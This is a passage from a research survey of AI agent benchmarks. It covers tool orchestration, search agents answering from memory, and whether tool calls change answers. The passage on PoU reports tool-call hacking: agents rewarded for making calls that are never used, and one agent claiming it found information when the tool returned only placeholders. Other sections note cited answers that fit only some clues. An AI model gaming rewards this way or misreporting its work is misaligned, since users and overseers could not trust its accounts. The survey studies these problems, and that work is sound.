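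| Benchmark | Tasks | Who wrote them | Servers or apps | Tools | Grader | What should make several tools necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 104 | A language model, with human inspection | 28 | 250 | Rules for valid calls, plus a language model that reads the trajectory | Chains of tools that feed each other |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | Human experts | 36 | 220 | A language model that checks the answer against a list of facts | Facts that sit on different servers |
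| MCPMark | 127 | Domain experts working with AI agents | 5 | About 50 | Scripts | Long tasks, mostly within one application |
| Toolathlon | 108 | Computer science researchers and students | 32 | 604 | A script for each task that checks the final state | Data in one application, changes due in another |
| Gaia2 | 800, plus 320 variants | Human annotators | 12 | 101 | A program that compares state-changing calls with a reference | Data spread over several apps, and events during the task |

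The last column matters most for orchestration, and the designs differ greatly in how much of it they force. In Toolathlon, the homework exists only in the test's mailbox, and the grades must end up in the course software, so an agent can't meet either requirement from memory. It can still choose which tools to use, because Li and colleagues also supply a Python tool and note that an agent with the right passwords could do the tasks from a command line.

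MCP-Atlas has less control over how the agent finds its answers. Many of its servers provide public information, such as web search, weather, maps and research papers, so the agent might find a fact on a different server from the one the expert used, or already know it. Bandi and colleagues report that 98.6% of tasks require at least two servers.

In MCP-Bench, 56 of the 104 tasks involve a single server, though one server can offer as many as 35 tools. The best model, GPT-5, scored about the same on single-server tasks (0.749) as on multi-server tasks (0.750), so the number of servers in a task is a poor measure of how hard the task is to plan.

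The benchmarks also differ in how much of the tool selection they leave to the agent. MCP-Bench adds ten irrelevant servers to every task, with more than 100 extra tools. Toolathlon loads only the servers that a task needs, so the agent still sees about 70 tools on average but doesn't have to work out which applications are relevant. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025) objects to the common practice of putting tools straight into the model's prompt, because in real use an agent may have to search among thousands of servers.

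### Where the scores stand

In the newest of these results, Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2% of MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 78.2%. Bandi and colleagues had three language models grade every answer. Depending on the grader, an agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth, so the order at the top means little. These scores and the 84.4% on BrowseComp are high enough to leave limited room for telling strong agents apart.

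The published scores on Toolathlon and Gaia2 are much lower, but they are for models from 2025. On Toolathlon, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 38.6% of its runs. It solved 51.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 20.4% all three times. GPT-5 had the highest score on Gaia2, averaging 42.1% over seven groups of tasks. It scored zero on the tasks with deadlines because the simulated clock kept running while it reasoned. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during its reasoning, it solved 34.4% of them, which would have raised its average to about 47%. These scores show how hard the tests were when they came out, but they are weak evidence of how well the best agents would do now.

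GPT-5's 0.749 on MCP-Bench is a composite score, not a success rate. The published figures match a simple average of four parts: valid tool calls, task completion, tool use and planning. Valid calls are easy even for the weakest model in the study, a small version of Llama, which scored 0.92 on that part and 0.18 on planning. More than half of its overall 0.428 therefore came from calling tools in the correct format. GPT-5 scored almost 1 on valid calls and 0.49 on planning. Readers interested in orchestration should use the planning score instead of the total.

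Bandi and colleagues sorted about 6,900 failures by cause. Errors in calling tools accounted for 36.7%. The rest were mostly failures to understand the task, to keep going long enough, or to combine the results correctly. On their evidence, orchestration and reasoning now cause more failures than calling tools does.

They also argue that the newest models fail at a later stage than their predecessors. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41.4% of its failures, and GPT-5.5 in only 3.6%. The share of failures in which the model combined its findings wrongly rose from 11.2% to 19.8%, but mostly because early stops made up a smaller share of the total. With early stops excluded, it rose only from 19.1% to 20.5%. The evidence is stronger for Claude Opus, where the same calculation gives a rise from about 14% in version 4.6 to 26% in version 4.7.

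### What the designs take for granted

These benchmarks all depend on three assumptions: a solver has to follow the annotator's path, more steps require more planning, and the model hasn't already learned the facts.

*MCPAgentBench* (2025) builds the assumption about paths into its grader. Its designers selected 178 tasks that each have, in their judgement, only one solution. By default, the grader compares the agent's tools and parameters with that solution, so an agent that solves the task another way fails. Most of the benchmarks in the table avoid this by grading results, or only the calls that change something. But designers often still describe their tasks in terms of the annotator's path. GAIA's levels count the steps that annotators took. When Bandi and colleagues write that a task requires two servers, their evidence is chiefly that an expert's solution used two. An agent that needs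 only one rightly earns full marks, but its pass then counts as a success at coordinating servers.

Every system that Mialon and colleagues tested on GAIA scored lower at each successive level, which they took as support for their levels. The decline is consistent with longer tasks needing more planning, but errors also compound on longer tasks whether or not the extra steps need planning.

Results from Toolathlon and Gaia2 are evidence against a close link between a task's length and its difficulty. For Toolathlon, Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns that models took. The middle and longest groups were about equally hard, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the longest. In Gaia2, one task asks the agent to add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. This can take many calls, but they are all alike and the plan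 fits in one sentence. The task belongs to a group that tests long sequences of changes. GPT-5 solved 69.2% of the tasks in that group, but only 40.4% of those in which it had to adapt to new events. Agents seem to have more trouble revising a plan than carrying out a long one.

Whether a model has already learned the facts in a task depends mostly on where they come from. A model can't have memorised the invented contacts in Gaia2 or the homework in Toolathlon's mailbox, but the questions in GAIA and BrowseComp are about public facts, any of which may be in its training data. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for inventing all the data in *E-Bench*.

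Results on MCP-Atlas hint at how much exposure might matter. Bandi and colleagues split the benchmark's tasks in half at random and published one half with solutions. Nearly every model did better on the public half, by as much as 9.6 points. If the private half were simply harder, all models should lose about the same amount on it, but OpenAI's models lost 8.4 points on average and the open-source models 3.8, while Kimi K2.5 gained slightly. Bandi and colleagues call the gaps a reason to investigate rather than proof that models had seen the tasks. A more direct test is to take the tools away and count how many questions a model can still answer.

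## Do search agents find answers or confirm what they already know?

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examines whether search agents discover answers on the web, or think of a likely answer first and use the web to confirm it. In its closed-book tests on four benchmarks, models had to answer from memory and reasoning alone. It also reports two experiments on what agents do when they can search.

The paper concludes that search agents mostly confirm what they already know, a habit it calls Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence. It gives strong evidence that models already know many of the answers, but weaker evidence that agents rely on that knowledge when they search.

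### Answering with the tools removed

The team tested six models on questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model tried every question four times, with instructions to make its best guess when unsure.

Pass@4, the share of questions that a model got right at least once in four attempts, ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, with a mean of 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp, whose answers are meant to be hard to find. On GAIA, every model scored at least 20.4%. GPT-4 Turbo got about 7% on GAIA without tools in 2023, but that figure doesn't count the best of four attempts.

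Pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is correct, so guessing can raise a model's score. MiniMax's 44.5% is compatible with an average accuracy per attempt of anything from 11.1% to 44.5%. Guessing blindly rarely works on BrowseComp, where the answer could be any person, song or institution. But a model that can find five candidates that include the answer, and picks one at random each time, will be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time.

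The HLE scores add little to the argument. HLE tests knowledge and reasoning, so Seed 2.0's closed-book score of 50.2% doesn't indicate a shortcut. Tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models, as expected for questions that mostly require expertise.

Su, Diao and colleagues had published similar baselines in *ToolOrchestra* (2025), a paper about training a small model to coordinate tools and other models. Their scores are plain accuracy, not the best of four attempts. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of five models answered correctly with no tools and with basic tools, including web search and a code interpreter. FRAMES is a set of factual questions that require information from several documents.

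| Model | HLE, no tools | HLE, tools | FRAMES, no tools | FRAMES, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 66.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 58.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 14.0 | 34.3 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 4.6 | 32.4 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 without tools achieved nine tenths of its score with tools, and using them cost about five times as much and took five times as long. Su and colleagues also used τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, but reported no scores without tools because no model can do its tasks that way. Success without tools is mainly a problem for benchmarks that ask about public facts.

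One response is to rank agents by how much they gain from tools. *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang, Hong et al., 2026) compared its own search agent with others and found that it scored lowest without tools but improved substantially with them. The paper treats this gain as a better sign of search ability than the final score. But its agent has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than trillion-parameter models such as Kimi K2.5, and smaller models generally remember fewer facts. The paper also shares authors and a scaffold with the LiveBrowseComp study, so it isn't independent support.

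The gain from tools is a flawed measure because a model that starts high has less room to improve. On BrowseComp, tools raised MiniMax's pass@4 by 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which started at 20.4%, by 49.4 points. The gains are closer as a share of the points each model had left to gain, at 51% and 62%. LiveBrowseComp also ran DeepSeek's closed-book test with reasoning mode off, which may have lowered its starting score and exaggerated its gain.

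Even a reliable closed-book score wouldn't show that a model used its memory when it could search, because it may look up answers it already knows. *From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the difference between knowing an answer and relying on memory for it. The paper reports a test of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 HotpotQA questions, most of which connect facts from two Wikipedia pages. The model answered 67% correctly when it was given no documents and told to use its own knowledge.

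When Chen and colleagues gave the model retrieved passages and told it to use nothing else, it answered 86% of the questions correctly. For 8 of the 100 questions, it gave a correct answer that appeared nowhere in the passages, so it evidently ignored the instruction and answered from memory. It could have answered two thirds of the questions from memory, so the share it actually answered that way could be anywhere from 8% to two thirds.

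### Searching when the answer isn't there

For the second experiment, the LiveBrowseComp team controlled what a search could return by using BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026). The team removed every document labeled as supporting an answer from the search index. They left irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual but had no access to the internet.

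The agents scored much worse than they did from memory, which suggests that failed searches did harm. The table gives the team's pass@4 figures in percent.

| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
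| Mean | 26.1 | 6.2 |

The fall doesn't depend on MiniMax, the outlier. Without it, the mean still drops from 22.5% to 5.8%.

The agents gave up correct answers because a search didn't support them, which suggests that they trusted the search more than their memory. The paper's explanation is that agents use search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when it doesn't. But agents committed to their guesses would have ignored the unhelpful results and given the answers they remembered, and their score would have stayed near 26%. Trusting the search is often reasonable, because a guess that nothing in a large collection supports is probably wrong. The agents had no way of knowing that someone had removed the relevant documents.

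The two conditions also used different instructions. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a candidate that fit most of the clues. The standard search prompt told them to cross-check information from several sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that follows the search prompt and finds nothing may decline to answer, and the grader counts a missing answer as wrong.

Instructions like these can have a very large effect. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini a second time on the HotpotQA questions without any documents, but told it to rely only on the supplied context and to say so if that wasn't enough. Its score fell from 67% to zero, even though the model's knowledge was the same both times. Their wording was stricter than the LiveBrowseComp team's, so this result probably overstates the effect in the blocked search.

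The hard negatives may have misled some agents too. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied how ten models react to conflicting documents. They invented small fictional worlds so that no model could already know the answers. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one that was neutral. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the first two.

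Two of the models from the blocked search, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5, took part. Putting the misleading document first raised the share of trials in which MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer by 66 percentage points, the largest effect for any model. MiniMax M2.5 often adopted the wrong answer even after opening the document with the right one. GLM-5 was much harder to mislead, with a rise of 7.6 points, but it declined to choose in 89% of trials.

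So when the supporting documents disappeared, MiniMax may have followed misleading ones while GLM declined to answer. Neither behavior would mean the agent was only looking for confirmation. Repeating LiveBrowseComp's blocked search with an instruction to guess, and counting how many failed runs ended without an answer, could separate these explanations.

### Where the queries come from

In its third experiment, LiveBrowseComp traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared, either a retrieved document or the model's own reasoning. For every model, the information in more than half of the queries first appeared in its reasoning. That share rose above 60% in later rounds, even though the agent had more retrieved material to build on by then. After a failed search, agents often just reworded the query.

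In the same study, when a search returned a supporting document, the models used it between 24.7% (GLM-5.1) and 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time. A document counted as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.

Both measurements are hard to interpret. A query that begins in a model's reasoning doesn't have to come from its memory. Suppose an agent reads that a singer was born in 1985, and the question mentions an album from the year she turned 30. The agent works out that this was 2015 and searches for her albums from that year. If no document has mentioned 2015, the query appears to come from the model, even though the agent correctly inferred the year from the birth date it found.

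Agents' low use of evidence may be partly because the collection repeats answers. Chen and colleagues found that the answer to a BrowseComp-Plus question typically appears in two documents and sometimes in as many as ten. Their system found the required evidence for 44% of questions if it had to retrieve every copy of the answer, but for 80% if one copy was enough. An agent that has already read the answer has little reason to mention it again when it finds another copy. Agents probably do overlook useful documents, but less often than their low use of evidence suggests.

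### A benchmark of facts less than 90 days old

To prevent agents from answering from memory, the team built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. They began with records from six constantly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. They discarded any event whose main facts someone could have known more than 90 days earlier. They also discarded famous events, since developers keep updating their models and headline news can reach a model within days. Of 459,000 news articles, about 1,000 remained.

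Annotators then wrote questions around the remaining events. Each question had to take several steps, have a single short answer, and include at least one clue from the past 90 days. The answer couldn't appear in the first three pages of search results for the question. In one example, the task is to name a film about diaspora whose director also plays the lead. One of its two production companies is named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film that came out in March 2026.

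Verifiers who had not written the questions followed each chain of sources and compared the official answer with alternatives that four models had proposed. They also looked for older pages, and rejected a question if these could replace all the recent ones. Three more people tried to solve each question, and the team dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. This left 335 questions.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table shows the scores of eleven models with tools, in percent accuracy averaged over four attempts (avg@4).

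| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
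| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

LiveBrowseComp reports the fall as roughly 25 to 40 points. That holds for nine of the models, but the two DeepSeek models lost less.

To check whether the new questions were harder, the team also tested people. Annotators who hadn't helped write the benchmark tried questions from both sets and could give up only after two hours. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is the study's best evidence that the models scored lower on the new questions because they didn't already know the answers.

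The number of searches also suggests that agents sometimes already suspected the answer. On BrowseComp, they finished a noticeable group of questions after very few searches, but that group largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

The size of the fall is less certain. Three of the older scores match, to the decimal, figures that Chu and colleagues had listed earlier in the year: Kimi K2.5's 60.6% and DeepSeek v3.2's 51.4% on BrowseComp, and DeepSeek v3.2's 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. They list the last of these as a run with context management, which shortens or clears the agent's history when it grows too long. The LiveBrowseComp team says it didn't use such methods. Some of the older scores therefore probably come from earlier runs under different conditions, which may account for part of the fall.

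The search service may also put agents at a disadvantage when they look for recent, obscure facts. All the agents used the same service, and the team acknowledges that scores may partly reflect what it covers. If it was slow to index new pages, agents would do worse on LiveBrowseComp for a reason unrelated to memory. People who could search in other ways might not be affected.

The team also argues that rankings on older benchmarks don't carry over to LiveBrowseComp. They report a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp scores, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. But most of the change in ranking comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Recalculating from the table gives a correlation of about 0.77 with that model and 0.92 without it. The four closed-source models (Seed, GPT, Claude and Gemini)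 were among the top five on BrowseComp and took the top four places on LiveBrowseComp. BrowseComp predicted the order of most models quite well, but its scores greatly overstated how often they could find something new.

Even when their prior knowledge was of little use, eight of the eleven agents scored higher than the 31% that people scored on the same benchmark. On BrowseComp, all the agents had scored far above the human score of 30%. These results suggest that the agents can find unfamiliar facts about as well as trained annotators, and that prior knowledge raises their scores well above that level on older questions.

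The agents may also have had some help from memory on the new questions, because only one clue has to be recent. In one example, the recent clue is a software vulnerability from 2026, but the answer is 2020, the year of a much older vulnerability. A model that can't answer such a question outright may still recall enough to guide its search.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *EvoBrowseComp*, a benchmark of 400 English and 400 Chinese questions that AI agents wrote. The answers depend on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% correctly with tools and 9.0% without them. This supports the view that fresh facts make memory much less useful.

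It is weaker evidence about how far search scores fall, because its questions aren't matched to BrowseComp's in difficulty. People solved only 22% of a sample within two hours. Some questions may also be faulty, since 12.2% of a sample failed at least one human check.

### Forcing an agent to search

A more direct approach is to let an agent search but forbid it to answer from memory. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini and live web search. In one version, the model decided whether to search. In the other, the software forced it to search for every question, and the prompt told it to use only what it found.

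The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The two sets of questions about company accounts come from Loong, a benchmark built on financial filings.

| Questions | Free to use memory | Search forced, memory forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 39.4 | 37.7 |
| Company accounts, single figures | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Company accounts, comparisons | 50.0 | 54.0 |

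No difference is larger than 4 points, which could be due to chance in sets of 50 or 100 questions. If the model's scores had depended heavily on memory, they should have fallen when it couldn't answer from memory.

The HotpotQA result is the most informative. When the model could choose whether to search, it gave 32% of its answers without citing any page, apparently from memory. It did no worse when it had to look everything up, so search could replace memory, at least for these questions.

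The BrowseComp-Plus result is much weaker evidence, though it looks more relevant to the LiveBrowseComp study. GPT-5 mini got none of those questions right in its closed-book test, so forbidding it to use memory took nothing away. LiveBrowseComp raises concerns about models that scored about 20% to 45% closed-book on BrowseComp-Plus, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with one of them.

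Even then, the instruction would only stop an agent from answering from memory, and the agent could still use memory to decide what to search for. For example, it could think of a singer, search for the name, and read the answer on the first page it opens. The answer would come from its search results, as instructed, but the search would be short because the agent already knew whom to look for.

### Is guessing and then checking a shortcut?

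Most people would consider it good research to start with a likely answer and check it. A doctor who suspects a particular illness, for example, orders the test for it. An agent's knowledge is also part of what its users pay for.

How sound the method is depends on how well the agent checks its candidate. On a BrowseComp question, it has to test the candidate against every clue and drop it if one doesn't fit. Chen and colleagues examined the 63 BrowseComp-Plus questions that GPT-5 mini failed when they forced it to search. In 33 cases, the model reported that it couldn't find an answer. In the other 30, it gave a candidate that fit only some of the clues, and it cited at least one source every time. For one question, it named the singer Amaarae when the answer was the birth name of someone else, Emmanuel Kwesi Danso Arthur Junior. A reader who saw the citation might think that the agent had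 checked its answer properly.

Psychologists have studied this mistake in people since Peter Wason's experiments in the 1960s. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two and tried sets such as 10, 12, 14, which fit the rule and made them more confident. But the rule was only that the numbers had to increase, which people could have found out by trying a set that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 10.

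*Failing to Falsify* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, and looks for bias in the evidence they collect rather than in how they interpret it. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how an early document that supports one view can lead a research agent to send similar queries, open more documents that support that view, and stop before finding any evidence against it.

In another set of fictional worlds, Xiao and Yu measured how accuracy changed when the user suggested a wrong answer before the agent began, compared with runs where the user suggested nothing. The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 42.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 scored a point or two higher with the wrong suggestion than without it.

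The affected models went wrong at different stages. Given the wrong suggestion, Luna searched differently, and the share of trials in which its search results included any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 points. GLM-5 found such documents as often as it did without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 21.2 points.

Telling an agent to look harder for opposing evidence therefore won't necessarily help. Xiao and Yu tried such instructions and found that agents sometimes opened more of the opposing documents but became less accurate.

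The setting was artificial, with fewer than 30 documents in each world, most of them about a sentence long. An agent may also defer more to a user's suggestion than to its own idea. Still, the Claude results suggest that an agent can start with a wrong hypothesis and correct it by searching. Guessing first isn't a flaw in itself, but it is useful to test how well an agent recovers from a bad guess.

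Whether relying on prior knowledge counts as a shortcut depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. Prior knowledge is an advantage on well-documented subjects, but a score on recent facts better indicates how an agent would investigate last week's events.

A pass that began with a good guess is weaker evidence of orchestration. An agent that starts from the clues has to decide which one to follow first and use what it finds to choose the next search. If it starts with the right name instead, it only has to check that name against the clues, which it can do in almost any order and without needing the result of one search to choose the next.

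## When an agent calls a tool, does the result change its answer?

An agent can call a tool and learn nothing from it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photo of street food. Before answering, it wrote and ran a short Python program that only reloaded and displayed the photo, without cropping, enlarging or measuring anything. A model with no tools answered the same question correctly on its first try.

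Anyone who skimmed the agent's trajectory would probably count this as a successful use of a code interpreter. To find out how often tools really help, Guo and colleagues compared the questions agents solve with tools to those they solve without them.

### The same questions with and without tools

One study tested two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to process images or do calculations while they reason. The questions came from 15 benchmarks of photos, text in images, charts, and mathematics with diagrams. Each agent answered the questions once with its tools and once with a prompt that forbade it to write code.

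Guo and colleagues trained a third model on questions from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's training data, after rewriting the worked examples to remove every tool call. They call it the Pure-Text Reasoner. It receives the images as input but reasons only in text.

Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved without them, by its tool-free version or the Pure-Text Reasoner. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

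Both figures make tools look less useful than they may be. A question counts as solvable without tools if either of two models answers it correctly, so adding the second model can only raise the overlap. The results for each benchmark imply that DeepEyesV2's tool-free version, on its own, solved about 85% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, so it missed about 15%, not 7%.

Thyme's figure is even less informative about tools, because Thyme called one on only 804 of more than 28,000 questions. It answered about 16,900 questions correctly, so at least 95% of its correct answers involved no tool call. DeepEyesV2 is a much better test because it called a tool on almost every question.

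### Four possible outcomes

For each question on which an agent calls a tool, Guo and colleagues compare its answer with the answer of a model that has no tools. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Already right:** both answers are correct.
- **Still wrong:** both answers are wrong.
- **Corrected:** only the answer with tools is correct.
- **Made wrong:** only the answer without tools is correct.

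The table compares DeepEyesV2 with its tool-free version. The figures are percentages of the questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool. TreeBench tests perception of fine detail in photos, ChartQA covers charts, and WeMath covers mathematics.

| Questions | Already right | Still wrong | Corrected | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 benchmarks | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| TreeBench | 22.3 | 47.5 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
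| ChartQA | 79.3 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| WeMath | 54.0 | 23.6 | 9.4 | 13.0 |

Across all the benchmarks, DeepEyesV2 answered 61.6% of questions correctly with tools and 61.7% without them. It answered 52.3% correctly both ways, 9.3% only with tools and 9.4% only without, so tools corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. Its output was slightly longer with tools, averaging 445 tokens instead of 413.

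Individual benchmarks differed from the average. Tools raised the agent's accuracy by 8.4 points on TreeBench and 5 points on ChartQA, but lowered it by 3.6 points on WeMath. Even the gain on TreeBench didn't require tools, because the Pure-Text Reasoner scored 42.2% there, compared with 41.5% for DeepEyesV2 with tools.

Tools probably didn't cause all the changes in either direction. Thyme called a tool on fewer than 1% of the mathematics and logic questions, yet its correctness differed between the two runs on about 15% of them. Nearly all of those differences must come from the change of prompt or from chance. DeepEyesV2's 9.3% and 9.4% probably include many such changes. Random changes should roughly cancel out, so the net effect near zero is more reliable than either figure alone.

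Comparing answers also can't show what a particular call contributed, so Guo and colleagues had a larger model read the trajectories. They checked a random 40% of its judgements by hand. On questions about text in images, 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's trajectories used tools only to confirm what the agent had already concluded. On questions about photos, 63.7% got nothing usable from the tool.

Tools contributed most often in mathematics, where the judge found that 40.4% of DeepEyesV2's trajectories obtained new, correct information from a tool and used it properly. But across all the benchmarks, the tool-free version also solved 59.7% of the questions on which the judge found such a contribution. A tool result can therefore be informative without being necessary for a correct answer.

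### Keeping only the call, or only the result

Guo and colleagues also tested which part of a tool call affects the agent's answer. In the call-only test, they kept the code the agent had written but replaced its output with an empty placeholder, then had the agent finish its answer. In the result-only test, they deleted the code and kept the output.

DeepEyesV2 scored higher with only its code than with only the output. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams, it scored 52.2% with both, 48.0% with the code alone and 40.2% with the output alone. On ChartQA, the scores were 88.1%, 87.1% and 80.2%, in the same order. Guo and colleagues conclude that much of the agent's behaviour depends on the form of the tool call.

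This shows that DeepEyesV2 can usually manage without the output, but writing the code may still help. An agent that writes a calculation in Python has already set out the steps of the solution and may be able to work out the result itself. In the result-only test, the output also appears with no call before it, which is unlike the agent's training and might confuse it even if the output is useful.

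Thyme showed the opposite pattern, with the output mattering slightly more than the call. But the two tests differed by at most 2.5 points in how closely they matched Thyme's normal results, and a gap that small means little for an agent that rarely calls a tool.

The study covers small models of about 7 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other agents. The choice of tasks is probably a greater limitation. In an image question, the model already has the picture, so a tool can only present the same information more clearly, whereas a search engine or file reader can supply information the model has never had.

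### Wrong results that overturn right answers

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) examined single tool calls by larger image agents. In its main test, a 30-billion-parameter model had six tools for tasks such as reading text, finding objects and estimating depth. The agent had to choose one of the answer options immediately before and after each call.

Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one and 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one. The other 78.3% made no immediate difference to the answer.

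Some of those calls may still have been necessary. In the marathon question, the agent needs the first search to find out which race to look up, but if it had to guess the percentage right after that search, its guess would be no closer than before. Measuring the immediate effect of each call therefore underestimates the value of calls whose results become useful later.

Skipping calls is a better test of whether an agent needs them. ToolGate is a small program that reads the trajectory so far and decides whether to let the next call run. With a 235-billion-parameter model, it cut calls per question from 1.34 to 0.20, while average accuracy barely changed, from 75.22% to 75.30%. So the agent could do without about 85% of its calls on these benchmarks. But accuracy fell by more than a point on each of two benchmarks of high-resolution images, where small details matter most.

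Wrong tool results can do more harm than useless ones. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before a tool returned something false, and in 43 of them (13.9%) the agent then switched to a wrong answer. This is a rough estimate, because a model labelled which outputs were false, and two rounds of its labels differed on 35% of the sampled calls.

A controlled experiment by Liu and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They showed the agent photos containing a known object, then inserted a false report that a detector had found no such object. On average, the agent gave a 0.99 probability that the object was visible after a true report, but only 0.14 after a false one. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradicted what it saw raised the probability after a false report to only 0.46.

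*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) defines the override rate as how often a corrupted tool result changes an agent's answer to a question it gets right without the tool. The study finds that agents continue to rely on corrupted results in more complex tasks and when they combine several tools.

In a multi-tool task, one tool can pass an error to the next. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model remembered the right identifier but a search returned a wrong one. The model put the wrong identifier into a program, which calculated a wrong answer. The search result clearly changed the answer, so using a tool result isn't by itself a sign of good orchestration. The agent also has to judge whether to believe the result.

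### How training can teach empty calls

*PoU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces empty calls to how developers train search agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward depends only on whether the output format is valid and the final answer is right.

Suppose a model can answer a question from memory, but runs a search anyway and doesn't use the results. It earns the same reward as an agent that found the answer in the search results, so training can reinforce the pointless search along with the correct answer. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking, in which the agent learns to make calls that look right and accompany high rewards, without learning to use the results.

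One example is DeepResearcher, an existing search agent that was retrained with the usual reward and a wider choice of information sources. Web searches then made up 94.6% of its calls, and it almost stopped opening pages. Its score on HotpotQA fell from 64.3% to 61.7%, despite the extra sources. That suggests it used its tools poorly, but not necessarily that the results had no effect on its answers. An agent may favour search because the extracts are often enough to answer a question.

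A more direct test is to corrupt what the tools return. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of tool responses with the word "content" and left the surrounding structure intact. DeepResearcher carried on as if the search had worked, writing that it had found the information and would now check something else. Ma and colleagues report that this happened consistently, but they give only one example and no rate, so it isn't clear how often the agent would ignore these placeholder responses.

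Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, makes the agent say after each tool response whether it was helpful, and cite the passages it relied on. The reward is the average of three parts. One checks that the citations are valid and consistent with the agent's verdict. Another checks whether the verdict depends on what the passages say:

reward = s × (q′ − q)

Here q is the probability that the agent assigns to "helpful" when it reads the real response, and q′ is the probability it assigns after the trainers alter that response. If the agent said "helpful", the trainers replace the cited passages with unrelated text and set s to −1. An agent whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and one whose probability stays the same earns nothing. If the agent said "not helpful", the trainers insert a passage that looks relevant and set s to +1, so the agent earns more if its probability rises.

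The last part concerns the final answer. Early in training, correct answers are still rare, so it mostly rewards answers that the cited passages support. As the agent improves, it gives more weight to correctness.

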